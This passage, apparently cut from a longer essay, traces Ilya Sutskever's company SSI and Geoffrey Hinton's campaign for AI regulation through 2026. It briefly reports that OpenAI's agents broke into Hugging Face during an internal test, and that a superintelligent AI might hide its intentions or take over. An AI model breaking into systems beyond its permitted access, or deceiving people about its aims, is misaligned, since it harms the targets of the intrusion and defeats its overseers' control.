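Sutskever announced the company, usually called SSI, on 19 June 2024, with the investor Daniel Gross and the researcher Daniel Levy. Its website advertises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", as Singh notes in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* The founders promised that product cycles would not distract them and that their business model would protect the work from "short-term commercial pressures". Sutskever told Bloomberg Businessweek that the company would do nothing else until it had built a safe superintelligence.

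This plan would deal with the complaint Leike had made about OpenAI a month earlier, because a company without products can't put them ahead of safety. But the founders also wrote that they would advance their AI's abilities "as fast as possible" while making sure that safety stayed ahead.

SSI's lack of revenue wasn't much of a sacrifice for Sutskever. Singh, citing The Economist, reports that SSI raised $1 billion within four months, later reached a valuation of $32 billion and has now raised $8 billion in total. Researchers founded 29 laboratories of this kind in two years, and fewer than 35 per cent of them had released anything commercial, so investors were evidently willing to wait. Bloomberg estimated in July 2026 that Sutskever's share of SSI was worth about $6.75 billion. In 2025 he turned down Meta's offer to buy the company. Gross, then chief executive, left for Meta, and Sutskever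 replaced him. Refusing the offer is better evidence that he wanted independence than the lack of revenue is, though he may also have expected the company to be worth more later.

The biggest test of SSI's founding plan came in 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) covered the partnership that SSI and the chip-maker Nvidia announced on 27 July. Nvidia planned to invest $5 billion, and SSI expected to increase its computing power about tenfold. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that a first product might be close. If SSI releases a language model that is not a superintelligence, it will have dropped its 2024 vow.

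Sutskever publicly defended OpenAI's structure in 2019 but didn't copy it at SSI, which raised conventional venture capital and has not described any outside body that could dismiss its chief executive over safety. Perhaps he concluded from November 2023 that a board like OpenAI's doesn't work when the staff side with the chief executive, which would be reasonable. But if he is right that whoever runs AGI will probably be a skilled politician and not a saint, people have as much reason to want a check on the head of SSI as on Altman.

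### Releasing AI gradually

Sutskever gave his fullest account of his current views in November 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he now attached more importance to releasing AI in steps, well before it became superintelligent. He argued that people need to see very powerful AI because they find it hard to imagine. Once they did, he expected companies to become more cautious, rivals to cooperate on safety, and governments and the public to want to act. He also said SSI might abandon its original plan because superintelligence might take a long time and because there was value in having the best AI out in the world.

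This brought Sutskever closer to Altman's view. OpenAI has long defended releasing its models in stages, arguing that society needs time to adapt to them. The press reported in 2023 that the two men disagreed about how fast to put AI on the market. Those reports may have exaggerated the disagreement, or Sutskever may have changed his mind. He could also favour showing the public new models while disliking the way OpenAI sold them to hundreds of millions of people.

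Sutskever has not become noticeably calmer about the danger. In a 2025 speech accepting an honorary degree from the University of Toronto, he said the day would come when AI "will do all the things that we can do". He also hinted that a superintelligent AI might not be honest about its intentions, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist*. In the Patel interview he said it would help if somebody could cap the power of the strongest systems, but that he didn't know how to do it. He did not pair this with a call for companies to slow down.

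### Hinton's campaign

Less than three months after the remark, Hinton publicly backed a brief in Musk v. Altman. Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, had filed it in December 2024 to support Musk's attempt to stop OpenAI from converting into a for-profit company. Hinton argued that OpenAI had made safety promises as a charity and received tax and other benefits, and that letting it discard the promises when they became inconvenient would set a bad example. In April 2025 he joined former OpenAI employees and others in a letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the conversion. The next month OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control.

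The letter's effect is hard to judge, because the attorneys general were already looking at the plan and Musk was already suing. But Hinton was now defending the structure that had let four directors fire Altman, in a way that didn't require the support of OpenAI's staff.

In October 2025 Hinton signed a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The ban would have stopped both OpenAI and Sutskever's company, SSI, which exists to build superintelligence.

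A year later, on 16 September 2026, Hinton spoke in Washington at a private briefing that Senator Bernie Sanders had convened for senators of both parties. According to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, the other speakers were the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The meeting was closed, as Fourlis (2026) reports in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, so the public knows of Hinton's warning mostly from his comments to journalists. He said Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act, because AI was now designing better AI and "we need to slow down". NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* takes the quotations from NBC News.

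*'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Hinton joined 400 scientists calling for a global body to contain AI. He was also answering Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who had attacked his predictions. NDTV's *Trump Doesn't Understand AI, Says Godfather Of AI* reports that Hinton told an interviewer people like Huang have a large financial interest in not slowing AI down. By then Nvidia had agreed to invest $5 billion in Sutskever's company.

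Hinton's demands are not entirely consistent. He signed a call for a ban in 2025 and asked for a slowdown in September 2026. But that same month he told The Atlantic that the point of regulation is "not to stop people developing things", but to make sure they do it in ways that help people, as quoted in Mint's *AI could target humans to reduce carbon dioxide*. The most natural reading is that he wants ordinary AI to continue under supervision and the attempt to build superintelligence to stop until people know how to control it, though he has not always made that distinction so clearly.

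Hinton's most specific proposal is an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration. Before releasing a model, companies would have to give an independent authority good statistical evidence that it does more good than harm. He compares releasing first and suing later to what happened with thalidomide, the drug that caused severe birth defects in the 1950s and 1960s. If he is right about the danger, the case for testing first is stronger for AI than for drugs, because "you don’t get a second chance" if AI takes over. Common Dreams quotes that remark in *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*.

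This proposal would apply only when a company released a model, so it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Hinton treats the break-in as a serious warning, which suggests he would also want inspectors inside the laboratories, or something like the global body he called for in October.

Hinton and Sutskever differ on how to release powerful AI. Sutskever wants people to encounter it early so that they take it seriously, even if some failures result. Hinton wants proof of safety before release, because he thinks one failure could be final. A regulator could combine these approaches by approving each small step separately. But if a company couldn't produce the evidence for the next step, Hinton would have it wait, and Sutskever hasn't said clearly what he would do.

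### Hinton on Altman and on the regret

Hinton's opinion of Altman has got worse since the remark. Asked in the June 2025 podcast whether Altman had a good moral compass, Hinton replied that we would see and that he didn't know him, though he suspected that money lay behind Altman's increasingly reassuring statements about AI. In a Guardian interview, which HK01's *諾奬得主AI教父警告* dates to 3 November 2026, he said he didn't trust Altman at all. He also found it extremely worrying that Altman ran one of the leading American AI companies, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*.

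Hinton made the same accusation against Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, saying that they and Altman understand the risks but don't care about them. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* quotes him as saying, "They'd rather have the money. That's my belief." This goes further than his charge in October 2024, because caring too little about safety is different from not caring at all. Hinton is in no better position than anyone else outside OpenAI to know which is true of Altman, though he did call his claim a belief.

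Less than four weeks later, Altman and Brockman said that AI companies should agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Sutskever had wished for a similar cap a year earlier but didn't know how to bring it about. The proposal seems to conflict with Hinton's claim that Altman doesn't care, but it committed OpenAI to little until other companies agreed to it. OpenAI had already paused some of its own work after the accidents of that summer, so a limit on every company would also have kept its rivals from pulling ahead.

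No comment by Hinton on Sutskever's regret has turned up in news coverage, though he may well have discussed it in one of his many long interviews. His closest known comment is what he said on the podcast. If Sutskever hadn't told him by June 2025 what happened at OpenAI, Hinton's pride in October 2024 rested on press reports and his opinion of Sutskever's character. He probably knew about the regret, since it was widely reported, but he would have had no private explanation of it. Nothing he has said about Altman since suggests that he has changed his mind about the firing.

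### What each man had to lose

The public documents show the two men moving apart after May 2023.

| Document | What its supporters wanted | Hinton | Sutskever |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on AI Risk*, May 2023 | To make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI staff letter, November 2023 | Altman's return and the board's resignation | Not an employee | Signed |
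| Encode's court brief, December 2024 | To stop OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company | Publicly backed it | Not a supporter |
| Letter to two attorneys general, April 2025 | The same | Signed | Did not sign |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban until it is safe and has public support | Signed | Not among the prominent signatories in press reports |
| Scientists' call, October 2026 | A global body to contain AI | Joined | Unclear |

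The right-hand column is not a good measure of how worried Sutskever is. In April 2025 he owned a large stake in OpenAI, and in October he was a witness in the lawsuit over the same conversion. By then he also ran a company whose only planned product was a superintelligence, so signing the statement would have meant asking governments to ban that product until other people agreed it was safe. He could agree with Hinton completely about the danger and still refuse to sign, if he thought SSI was more likely than its rivals to build superintelligence safely. But the head of every leading laboratory could make the same argument, and each has a financial reason to believe it.

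Hinton had no such conflict. Google had paid $44 million for his company, as Confino recounts, and he was 75 and at the end of his career when he left. OpenAI couldn't dismiss him or take back his shares, so he could call Altman untrustworthy without losing anything he needed. He has since put a lot of time into the campaign, and told the makers of a new documentary that he felt a duty to use his reputation for the cause. That reputation is the main thing he is risking, because if Congress does nothing and 2027 passes quietly, people will remember that he gave it about a year to act.

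Hinton might find it harder to criticise Google, since he has friends there. The documentary also features Demis Hassabis, a former colleague who heads Google's AI laboratory. Google is in the same race, and Hinton has said that "winning a race to superintelligence is a lot like winning a global nuclear war". But when he told the Guardian which leaders would rather have the money, he named neither Hassabis nor Sutskever, whose company is in that race too. He may have good reasons to think better of both men, because he worked with them for years. He told the podcast that he didn't know Altman.
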